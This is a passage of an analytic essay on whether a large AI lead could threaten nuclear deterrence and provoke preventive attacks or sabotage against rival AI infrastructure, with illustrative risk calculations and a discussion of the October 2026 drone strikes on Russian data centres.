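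Five cases without an attack would not be surprising even if such fears were quite dangerous. If each had a 20 per cent chance of leading to an attack, all five would pass without one about a third of the time. The cases are better evidence that leaders look for alternatives than that the risk is close to zero.

One early Soviet attempt to fix such a weakness quickly nearly ended in war. In 1960 the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall wrote that Soviet bombers needed six to eight hours to load their weapons and were "sitting ducks". American satellites then showed that the Soviet Union had hardly any long-range missiles ready, and in 1961 Kennedy had a first-strike plan drawn up, though he did not use it. The following year, Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to defend Cuba and how much he wanted to make up for the Soviet weakness,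 but placing missiles there was much faster than building a long-range force. The United States discovered them and blockaded the island, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than in any of the cases in the table.

Luck may also have mattered in 1983, when the Soviet warning system gave a false alarm during the RYAN scare. The officer on duty judged it a malfunction. Another officer, or a more convincing alarm, might have led to a different decision.

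### Why AI is harder to judge than missiles or reactors

American analysts misjudged the accuracy of Soviet missiles because they could not inspect the guidance equipment. Similarly, as Bracken noted, a picture of a data centre does not show what its software can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that current methods of assessing AI's abilities are unreliable, so two governments could study the same rival and reach very different conclusions about the danger.

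A spy could reduce this uncertainty, as Walker did for the Soviet Union, but would need access to the right secrets. Stealing a general-purpose model would reveal how well the rival's AI could reason or write software, but not whether the rival's navy had trained a better sonar program or had enough sensors in the right places. The lagging state might therefore prepare for the wrong threat.

AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the Osirak reactor, because the same data centres can serve banks, hospitals, scientists and armed forces, and a company may own them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also think leaders may dismiss the most extreme AI forecasts as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. But they warn that a government might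 accept the risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

AI's general usefulness also makes a negotiated solution harder. The United States could give up the Pershing II without losing anything its economy needed, but giving up a lead in general AI would also hurt its economy.

Time may be the most important difference. The Soviet Union took eight years to develop and deploy the Topol, and much of a decade to move most of its submarine patrols closer to home. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large AI lead could build a disarming capability in two to five years. That estimate is speculative, but if it is roughly right, a lagging state could not rely on responses this slow.

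## Would a lagging state attack before the window opens?

During the Cold War, no nuclear-armed state that feared for its deterrent attacked the rival it feared. Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether that restraint would survive a large AI gap. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at one extreme, as thinking preventive conflict least likely, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the other. Those three argued in 2025 that states would sabotage any rival on its way to dominance. Most of this work is about AGI and the overall balance of power. It applies to the nuclear deterrent only where a lagging state could hope to protect its submarines and launchers by attacking.

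### Burdette and Demelash on preventive war

Burdette and Demelash take rapid progress towards AGI as given and ask how it would affect relations between states. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that they think matter most. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Applied to a nuclear deterrent, the variables are:

1. The expected shift in power. A lagging state would ask how many of its submarines and launchers the rival could track, how soon and for how long.
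2. How well an attack would work. Bombing data centres helps only if it stops the rival from tracking those submarines and launchers.
3. What the attack would cost, including retaliation.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A rival that would make excessive demands once it was stronger counts too, even if it never went to war.

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general, which would include strikes that did not lead to war.

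A lagging state that attacked to protect its deterrent would be trying to prevent a monopoly, so by this reasoning the leading state is more likely to attack, when its rival is about to catch up. This makes sense if AI has already given the leading state better missile defences and cyber weapons, because it would expect to lose less in a war. In the earlier example of a window from 2033 to 2038, the most dangerous years might therefore be 2036 and 2037, just before the replacement force was ready.

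The low probability estimate is a judgement about a situation that has never occurred, and it depends on what leaders believe. According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the winner's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, lagging states may think they have time to catch up. New tracking systems would probably spread slowly, since satellites alone take at least a year or two to build, but better software for existing sensors could spread much faster.

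### A balance of risks

A rough calculation shows how much depends on belief. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. An attack pays only if

s × w × x × L > r × N + K

The terms are:

- s: the share of the danger that the attack removes
- w: the chance that the deterrent will become exposed
- x: the chance that the leading state then exploits this
- L: the loss if it does
- r: the chance that attacking leads to nuclear retaliation now
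- N: the loss from that retaliation
- K: all the other costs of attacking

Suppose s is 50 per cent, w is 20 per cent and x is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the two losses are equal and that the attack has no other downsides. The attack then removes a 1 per cent chance of disaster, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 1 per cent. The table shows how this limit changes with a government's beliefs about exposure and its rival.

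| Chance of exposure (w) | Rival very unlikely to exploit it (x = 1%) | Rival unlikely to exploit it (x = 10%) | Rival as likely as not to exploit it (x = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 4.5% | 22.5% |

The least worried government in the table should not accept even a one in 1,000 risk of nuclear retaliation, while the most worried could accept more than one in five. The two governments might face the same rival with the same sensors. Research on sonar and satellites can help a government estimate w, but x depends on what it thinks the rival wants.

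Some of the assumptions make attacking look better than it probably is. A leading state might use its advantage to extract concessions instead of launching a nuclear attack. If the lagging state thought making those concessions was a tenth as bad as nuclear retaliation, every figure in the table would fall to a tenth of its value. The attack could also make the rival more hostile. If it halved the chance of exposure but made the leading state twice as likely to exploit that exposure, the danger would stay the same. On the other hand, leaders who expected their rival to overthrow them might consider L greater than N and accept more risk.

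### What an attack could destroy

Karl Mueller of RAND wrote a chapter on deterring such attacks for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. His list of possible targets includes data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination.

A state worried about its deterrent would find it hard to choose a target, because AI is only one part of a tracking system. Destroying large data centres would slow the research route, in which general AI designs cheaper satellites and drones. It would do little about a sonar classifier the rival had already trained, because the rival's navy could keep copies and run them on much smaller computers. Attacking radar satellites would make launchers harder to track more directly, but only until the rival replaced the satellites. In many cases, s would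 therefore be well below 50 per cent.

The scale of the task is another obstacle. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The leading state can make an attack even less useful. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare ones. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States combine this resilience with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

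### Sabotage that the victim may not trace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to use measures short of open war. As Mazarr describes their argument, rivals would sabotage a state that raced for dominance in AI, with methods ranging from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical damage to data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat of sabotage will keep any state from trying to dominate. Patell and Guest list the three among the writers who say sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence.

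The claim that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" is too strong. Russia already has a large disadvantage, and there is little public evidence that it has tried to close the gap by sabotaging American AI projects. Russian leaders may not yet see the gap as a threat to their survival. If so, whether they turn to sabotage depends on whether they come to see it that way, and not just on the size of the gap.

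Mueller argues that sabotage is harder to deter than bombing. No state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but one that expects to hide a cyberattack has little reason to fear punishment. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI in return may not help, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice some of its AI to set back a rival's better AI.

In the illustrative example, sabotage that removed a tenth of the danger would justify at most a 0.2 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation. Suppose the victim has a one in five chance of tracing the sabotage and, having traced it, a 1 per cent chance of retaliating with nuclear weapons. The risk is then 0.2 per cent, which cancels the benefit. If the victim could never trace the sabotage, the operation would easily be worthwhile. But one act of sabotage may not delay a large programme for long. If the saboteur carried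 out ten operations with the same chance of being traced, the victim would trace at least one about 89 per cent of the time. Mueller also notes that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

### Why leaders might take the risk anyway

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more worried about open war. He warns that if a state believed its rival was close to having AI that could instantly neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, but the attack he describes is preventive. His main reason is the speed of AI progress, which could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. The Cold War powers had a long time to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and set up talks between their armed forces.

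Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. But he takes no position on robotics, and finding submarines requires sensors in the sea, which no state can build in weeks. Rapid AI progress could frighten a government long before it made that government's deterrent vulnerable. The time needed to build sensors is a reason to doubt that Brundage's instant threat will appear, but it would do little to stop a government from attacking if it believed the threat had already appeared.

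*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. They argue that states have an incentive to attack a rival if they believe AGI would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whom Patell and Guest cite, favour avoiding that danger by not developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at all.

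An incentive to attack leads to war only if deterrence also fails. Mueller sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI unless leaders believe AI makes the world much more dangerous. Leaders usually avoid large risks when they recognise them, but desperate ones sometimes don't. Mueller's example is Japan's disastrous decision to go to war with the United States in 1941, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. But the United States did not yet have nuclear weapons in 1941. Japan also had a deadline, because the United States had cut off Japan's oil and the Japanese navy was using up its reserves. A state that fears a window of vulnerability in the 2030s has no comparable deadline.

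Mueller advises a state that leads in AI not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily, but notes that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate to attract investment. Political statements add to the problem. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US commission's 2024 call for a government AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. A Chinese planner could read such statements as evidence both that AI will be decisive and that the United States intends to exploit it.

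Exercises run by RAND give some evidence that beliefs about the technology affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants advised on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants considering the same scenario reached different conclusions because they had different ideas about what AGI was. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to the first state to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, an aggressive response need not be an attack, and advice given in an exercise is a poor guide to what leaders would do if a mistake could destroy their country.

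### Striking early or waiting for evidence

A preventive attack works best early, before the rival has built its satellites and underwater drones. But at that point the attacker also knows least about whether those systems will work.

Suppose that in 2028 a lagging state puts the chance of exposure at 10 per cent, and that attacking then would remove 60 per cent of the danger. By 2031 it will know whether the threat is real, but the rival will have built part of the system, so an attack will remove only 40 per cent of the danger. By 2034 the system will be complete and an attack on the rival's AI will achieve almost nothing. As before, x is 10 per cent, the two losses are equal and there are no other losses.

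In this example, attacking in 2028 is justified only if the risk of nuclear retaliation is at most 0.6 per cent. If the state waits until 2031, there is a 90 per cent chance it will find that it has no reason to attack, and it will have avoided that risk. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of retaliation is below about 0.2 per cent. Early action makes sense mainly for operations that are very unlikely to provoke retaliation, such as sabotage that is hard to trace. It is better to postpone an open missile strike, but by the time the evidence is good enough to justify one, the strike may no longer achieve much.

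Real evidence would rarely be as clear as in the example. Mazarr argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and its military benefits to take years to arrive. If he is right, waiting would seldom look much more dangerous to a government than it had the month before. His argument is weaker if progress is sudden, and he accepts that leaders who expect a sudden change may act on that belief even if they are wrong.

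RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a research summary, notes that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. In the risk calculation, a government that assumed the worst would treat a high w as fact.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the greatest danger, so faster and more open development might be safer. She suggests monitoring computing power and energy use so that states can see what their rivals are developing. Such monitoring could calm fears about a secret AGI programme, but it would not show how well a rival's navy could hear submarines. It could also backfire if it confirmed that the leading state was far ahead.

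### What Chinese and Russian leaders appear to believe

There is little public evidence that China's leaders see a reason to attack soon. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official Chinese views, Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual and consider the spread and use of AI as important as having the most capable model. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A government that thought superintelligence would decide its survival would probably be racing harder. But these are outsiders' summaries of what experts and officials appear to think, and the few people who would decide whether to attack may think differently.

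*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the American think tank IAPS, gives one possible reason for the calm. IAPS suggests that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. It also expects China to follow American AI development closely, because American projects probably won't be secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. Good espionage should keep Chinese beliefs fairly accurate. But if the sceptics are wrong, they may have to change their minds quickly, and Burdette and Demelash worry most about leaders who suddenly expect rapid change.

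Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. In that case, an attack on American laboratories could destroy the research that China hoped to copy. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether the US government could control and use AGI built by a private laboratory. Patell and Guest cite evidence against this last suggestion. After DeepMind, a British-based company owned by Google's parent, built a program that beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

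Copying American AI advances would protect China's economy better than its nuclear deterrent. If the US Navy secretly developed much better sonar software and China copied it two years later, Chinese submarines might be exposed for those two years. Having the same software would not make them quieter, either. Chinese planners could therefore worry about submarine tracking even if they doubted that AGI was near. The 2018 RAND study found signs of this worry, but so far China's visible response has been to build up its own forces, which does not require attacking American AI.

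There is even less evidence about Russian leaders. The RAND study's account of Russian fears about AI is eight years old. Russia developed Poseidon and Burevestnik mainly in response to missile defences, so they do not show that Russian leaders expect AI to expose their mobile launchers or have considered attacking to prevent it. A government planning sabotage would keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring about either country.

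### How years of fear could affect a later crisis

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon guesses that even if AI made leaders more confident in a nuclear first strike, they would still be unlikely to plan one in the short run. He reasons that they could not test it and would rarely gain enough to justify the risks. He thinks the danger would more likely come from each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis or at the start of a war.

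Fearon compares a crisis with a planned strike by the state that has gained an advantage, usually the leading state. A lagging state has even less reason to plan a nuclear first strike, because it is worse at finding its rival's forces. But in a crisis, it would have more reason to fear losing its own forces.

Suppose China and the United States confront each other over Taiwan in 2034, after Chinese planners have spent years worrying that the Americans can track their mobile missile launchers. To be safe, China sends the launchers out of their garrisons early. American satellites detect the movement within minutes. American planners know the launchers will soon be harder to destroy, and they cannot tell whether China is protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them. Chinese planners realise the Americans may be tempted to strike now, so they consider firing first. Each side's fear gives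 the other more reason to be afraid, even though neither wanted a war over AI.

Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can win even if its conventional forces are weaker. A state that trusts its deterrent can raise its bid slowly and see how the other side responds, but one that expects to lose its missiles in the first hours may think it has to choose quickly between giving in and using them.

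Hidden cyberattacks could make such a crisis worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win. They also warn that fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack, even if those fears were unjustified.

This indirect route could add more to the risk of nuclear war than planned attacks, as another illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a serious crisis has a 5 per cent chance of starting in any year, and each crisis has a 2 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war over ten years is then about 1 per cent. If years of suspicion, launch on warning and delegated launch authority raise the risk in each crisis to 6 per cent, the ten-year risk rises to about 3 per cent. Planned preventive attacks would add as much risk only if they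 had a 2 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war over the same ten years.

Fearon proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which he thinks is possible even against very advanced AI. He also warns that some measures states take to restore their deterrents could themselves be dangerous.

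## Would a state whose AI was attacked escalate out of this fear?

A state can also fall behind because an enemy destroys or sabotages its AI, and something close to this happened to Russia in October 2026. According to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres between 8 and 18 October. Three belonged to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, and one of those housed two of the company's three supercomputers. Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. The strikes did not make Russia's submarines and mobile launchers any easier to find.

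A victim might still escalate because it may expect to lose the ability to hide its nuclear forces as its rival's AI keeps improving and its own stands still. The attack has also shown hostile intent. In the earlier risk calculation, a government that saw a 20 per cent chance of its forces being exposed and a 10 per cent chance that its rival would exploit this could accept at most a 1 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation. If being attacked raises both estimates to 30 per cent, the limit rises to 4.5 per cent, mostly because the government now thinks its rival is more likely to exploit the exposure.

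The threat of sabotage proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) can keep the peace only if victims do not escalate. Hardly anyone has studied how a nuclear-armed victim would respond, and research on preventive attacks is mostly about why a state would strike a rival's AI. Judgements about what a victim would lose and how fast it would recover are therefore inferences from related work, and the rebuilding times and attack rates below are illustrative.

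### Posen's account and the missing loss

The closest existing theory comes from the political scientist Barry Posen, whose 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a conventional war between nuclear powers could turn nuclear without either side intending it. One side's attacks on ordinary military targets also destroy nuclear forces or the systems that protect them. In the confusion of war, the other side cannot tell whether this is an accident or the start of a disarming first strike, so it may use nuclear weapons while it still can. One of Posen's main examples was the American plan to hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters, which would probably have sunk missile submarines along with attack submarines.

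| | Posen's conventional war | Attack on AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker hits | Ships, air defences, radars | Data centres, or the models in them |
| Nuclear forces lost at once | Some | None |
| What the victim fears | Losing the rest within days | Losing its ability to hide in some years |
| What the victim can go by | Its own losses | A forecast of its rival's tracking |

In Posen's account, a state escalates because it is immediately losing nuclear forces, which an attack on AI would not cause. Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russia's strategic bombers fits the account much better because it destroyed part of Russia's nuclear force during a conventional war, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

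The distinction no longer holds if a data centre also serves the nuclear forces. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified its March 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf by claiming that the centres supported enemy intelligence. If a data centre processed signals from warning satellites, destroying it could leave the victim less able to detect a missile launch, and the attacker might not know it had done this.

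If hackers sabotage a state's AI laboratories, its government may also wonder whether they have reached its launch networks. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that hidden intrusions make states less confident that any complex military operation will work. He thinks this could slightly discourage war if both sides are equally unsure. But a state that had just lost its AI might be worse than its rival at finding intruders, so the doubt would be mostly on its side.

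### Which losses would make a force easier to find?

Large training clusters, which a state uses to create new general-purpose models, are the most conspicuous targets. Destroying them does little immediate harm to a hidden nuclear force because copies of finished models survive, but the state loses future progress, including research that might have made decoys, drones and sensors cheaper.

The computers that run trained models matter more from day to day, for example in searching sonar recordings for intruding attack submarines. But a sonar classifier can run in a shore station or aboard a ship, and an ordinary laptop can predict when a satellite will pass over a launcher.

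Data could be the hardest loss to repair. A navy that lost ten years of recordings from its bastions would need another ten years to record as many winters. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, although most customers recovered by using copies elsewhere.

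Copies are easy to keep. If 1,000 underwater microphones each recorded 10,000 two-byte samples a second, ten years of recordings would take up about 6,300 terabytes. That would fit on about 320 disks of 20 terabytes each, which could be kept in a small room.

Cutting the cables to the victim's seabed sensors would be a better way to expose its submarines than bombing a training cluster. If an attacker cut those cables, the victim would have good reason to see that as an attack on its deterrent, and the situation would be much closer to the one Posen described.

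### What the victim could still run

The victim could fall back on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. The Nvidia A100 chips in Yandex's supercomputers have up to 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 13 could hold the model, and two standard eight-chip servers could run it. An attacker could hardly find every such pair of servers in a large country.

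Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, but Russia was not using the best ones before the attack. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia was as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Pimpale's forecast for Russia was similar. If both are right, Russia could probably download models about as good as the ones it lost. China would lose more, because it is closer to the frontier, but copies of the models its companies have published would survive on computers around the world.

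Being behind in general-purpose AI matters less for sonar. Relying on open-weight models has risks, though, because foreign developers could stop publishing new ones and a military would have to check a rival's model for hidden flaws.

### Rebuilding time and fielding time

Bombing the victim's data centres mainly slows its countermeasures and does not improve the attacker's sonar or satellites. The bombing therefore matters most if the attacker finishes its tracking system before the victim recovers.

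Suppose an attack in January 2027 sets the victim back by 18 months, and the attacker starts a seven-year tracking programme at the same time. The victim recovers in July 2028 and has five and a half years to use its restored AI before the tracking system is ready in January 2034. The table compares this with faster programmes and a slower recovery. Pimpale estimates that a submarine-tracking system would take two to four years.

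| Time to rebuild | 2-year tracking programme | 4-year tracking programme | 7-year tracking programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months to spare | 2.5 years to spare | 5.5 years to spare |
| 4 years | 2 years late | No time to spare | 3 years to spare |

Russia may belong in the lower row, because it cannot easily replace its American-designed chips. But even a state that recovers too late can start building decoys, covering roads and sending more submarines to sea the day after the attack, because none of these measures requires advanced AI.

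The margin would be much smaller if the attacker had started its programme earlier. A seven-year programme begun in January 2022 would be ready in January 2029, only six months after the victim recovered from an 18-month setback. Better software for existing sensors could be ready even sooner. The margin is therefore reassuring only if the victim knows roughly how far along its rival is.

### When one attack becomes a campaign

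Repeated attacks could make the gap permanent. Suppose they come at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each one forces the victim to start rebuilding from scratch. If a rebuild takes T years without interruption, the average time until the victim completes one is

E = (e^(λT) − 1) / λ

If T is 18 months, one attack every two years raises the average to 2.2 years. One attack a year raises it to 3.5 years, and two a year raise it to 9.5 years, which is longer than the seven-year tracking programme.

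A victim could reasonably read the first attack as the start of a campaign. Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centres, and then lost three in four days. Data centres are large and cannot move, and according to Fortune, even a drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do them lasting damage. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), the historian Phillips OBrien expects them to become targets even in conflicts short of war.

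This is the best argument that the fear would be justified, but it applies much more to large training clusters than to the computing a navy needs. A state can hide a few servers more easily than a huge data centre, so a bombing campaign could keep it from training leading general-purpose models without stopping it from analysing sonar. The victim would have most reason to worry if it believed that general AI would soon make satellites and underwater drones much cheaper, because missing several years of progress would then be dangerous.

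The attacker would also have to keep bombing a nuclear-armed state. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that nuclear and conventional forces probably deter large attacks on American or Chinese AI infrastructure. He is equally sure that some smaller or more ambiguous attacks would carry little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody can know in advance exactly which attacks would provoke one. An attacker could therefore provoke a nuclear response by accident, even after several attacks that did not.

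### Retaliation or fear for the deterrent?

If a state escalated after an attack on its AI, outsiders might struggle to tell whether it was retaliating, as it would for the bombing of a refinery or a port, or feared for its nuclear deterrent. Retaliation can end when the attacks do, but fear for the deterrent could outlast a ceasefire because the rival would keep getting better at tracking the state's nuclear forces.

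Russia's public response in October 2026 looked like retaliation. Russia had already hit Ukrainian data centres before Ukraine struck Yandex, and Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky described the first Yandex strike as a response in kind. A week later, President Vladimir Putin blamed Ukraine for starting the exchange of strikes and said Russia was answering, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026). His spokesman treated the damage largely as a business problem. In Digi24's *Kremlinul afirmă că guvernul discută problemele companiei Yandex în urma atacurilor ucrainene*, he calls Yandex a strong company that is taking urgent steps to repair the damage.

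Nuclear threats followed in November, but for other stated reasons. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that the mass use of non-nuclear weapons to cause disasters could justify a "preventive" nuclear strike, according to Vesti.bg's *Медведев заплаши с „превантивен ядрен удар* (2026). A strike in response to attacks that had already happened would be retaliation rather than prevention. Medvedev also named secret Western deliveries of nuclear weapons to Ukraine as a trigger, but wrote that events had not yet made nuclear use directly necessary.

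The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, considers such threats part of a campaign to frighten Ukraine's allies. According to 24tv.ua's *Медведєв знову погрожує ядерним ударом* (2026), the institute found that Ukraine's many strikes inside Russia had not made Russian nuclear use more likely. It also noted that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists a mass cross-border drone or missile attack as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. Russia could therefore cite its doctrine after a large drone raid on data centres even if it did not fear for its submarines.

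The Russian case is a weak test of that fear because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and cannot hunt missile submarines in the Arctic. A United States attack on Chinese AI would be a much better test, but no such attack is publicly known. Mueller points out that either country might strike the other's AI during a war over Taiwan simply to weaken its economy or armed forces. The motives would then be especially hard to separate.

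A victim's actions might show its motive better than its statements. If it quickly bombed the attacker's data centres, it would probably be retaliating. If it attacked tracking satellites or ordered quieter submarines, it would more likely be worried about its deterrent. Dispersing mobile launchers would fit either motive, since a government might do it to protect the launchers or to make a threat of retaliation more believable.

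### Riding out an attack on AI

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI infrastructure resilient enough that an attack would not halt its progress. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster and keep leaders' options open however the technology develops, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

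The advice is for the United States, but a lagging state could use it too. In the example with two attacks a year, rebuilding in six months instead of 18 would shorten the average recovery from 9.5 years to about ten months. A government that expected to recover this quickly would have much less reason to treat the first attack as the start of a permanent decline.

Mueller's chapter lists air defences, concealment, hardening, spare capacity and the ability to rebuild as protections against attack. Ukraine limited the damage from Russian strikes by storing critical data in allied European countries, while Russia requires companies to keep their data in the country. Protecting a whole AI industry is expensive, and an attacker can strike whatever remains exposed. Protecting only what the deterrent needs would cost far less, because that is mostly copied recordings, specialised models and a few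 hidden servers.

Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other, not because each constantly threatened to strike first. These commitments would be hard to trust in a crisis, so they would work best if each country's AI could survive an attack by the other.

Resilience may be less reassuring when the leading state has it. Mueller thinks measures that protect AI seldom threaten anyone, because they add little offensive power. But if the leading state's data centres could not be sabotaged, a frightened lagging state would lose one of its less destructive ways to slow its rival.
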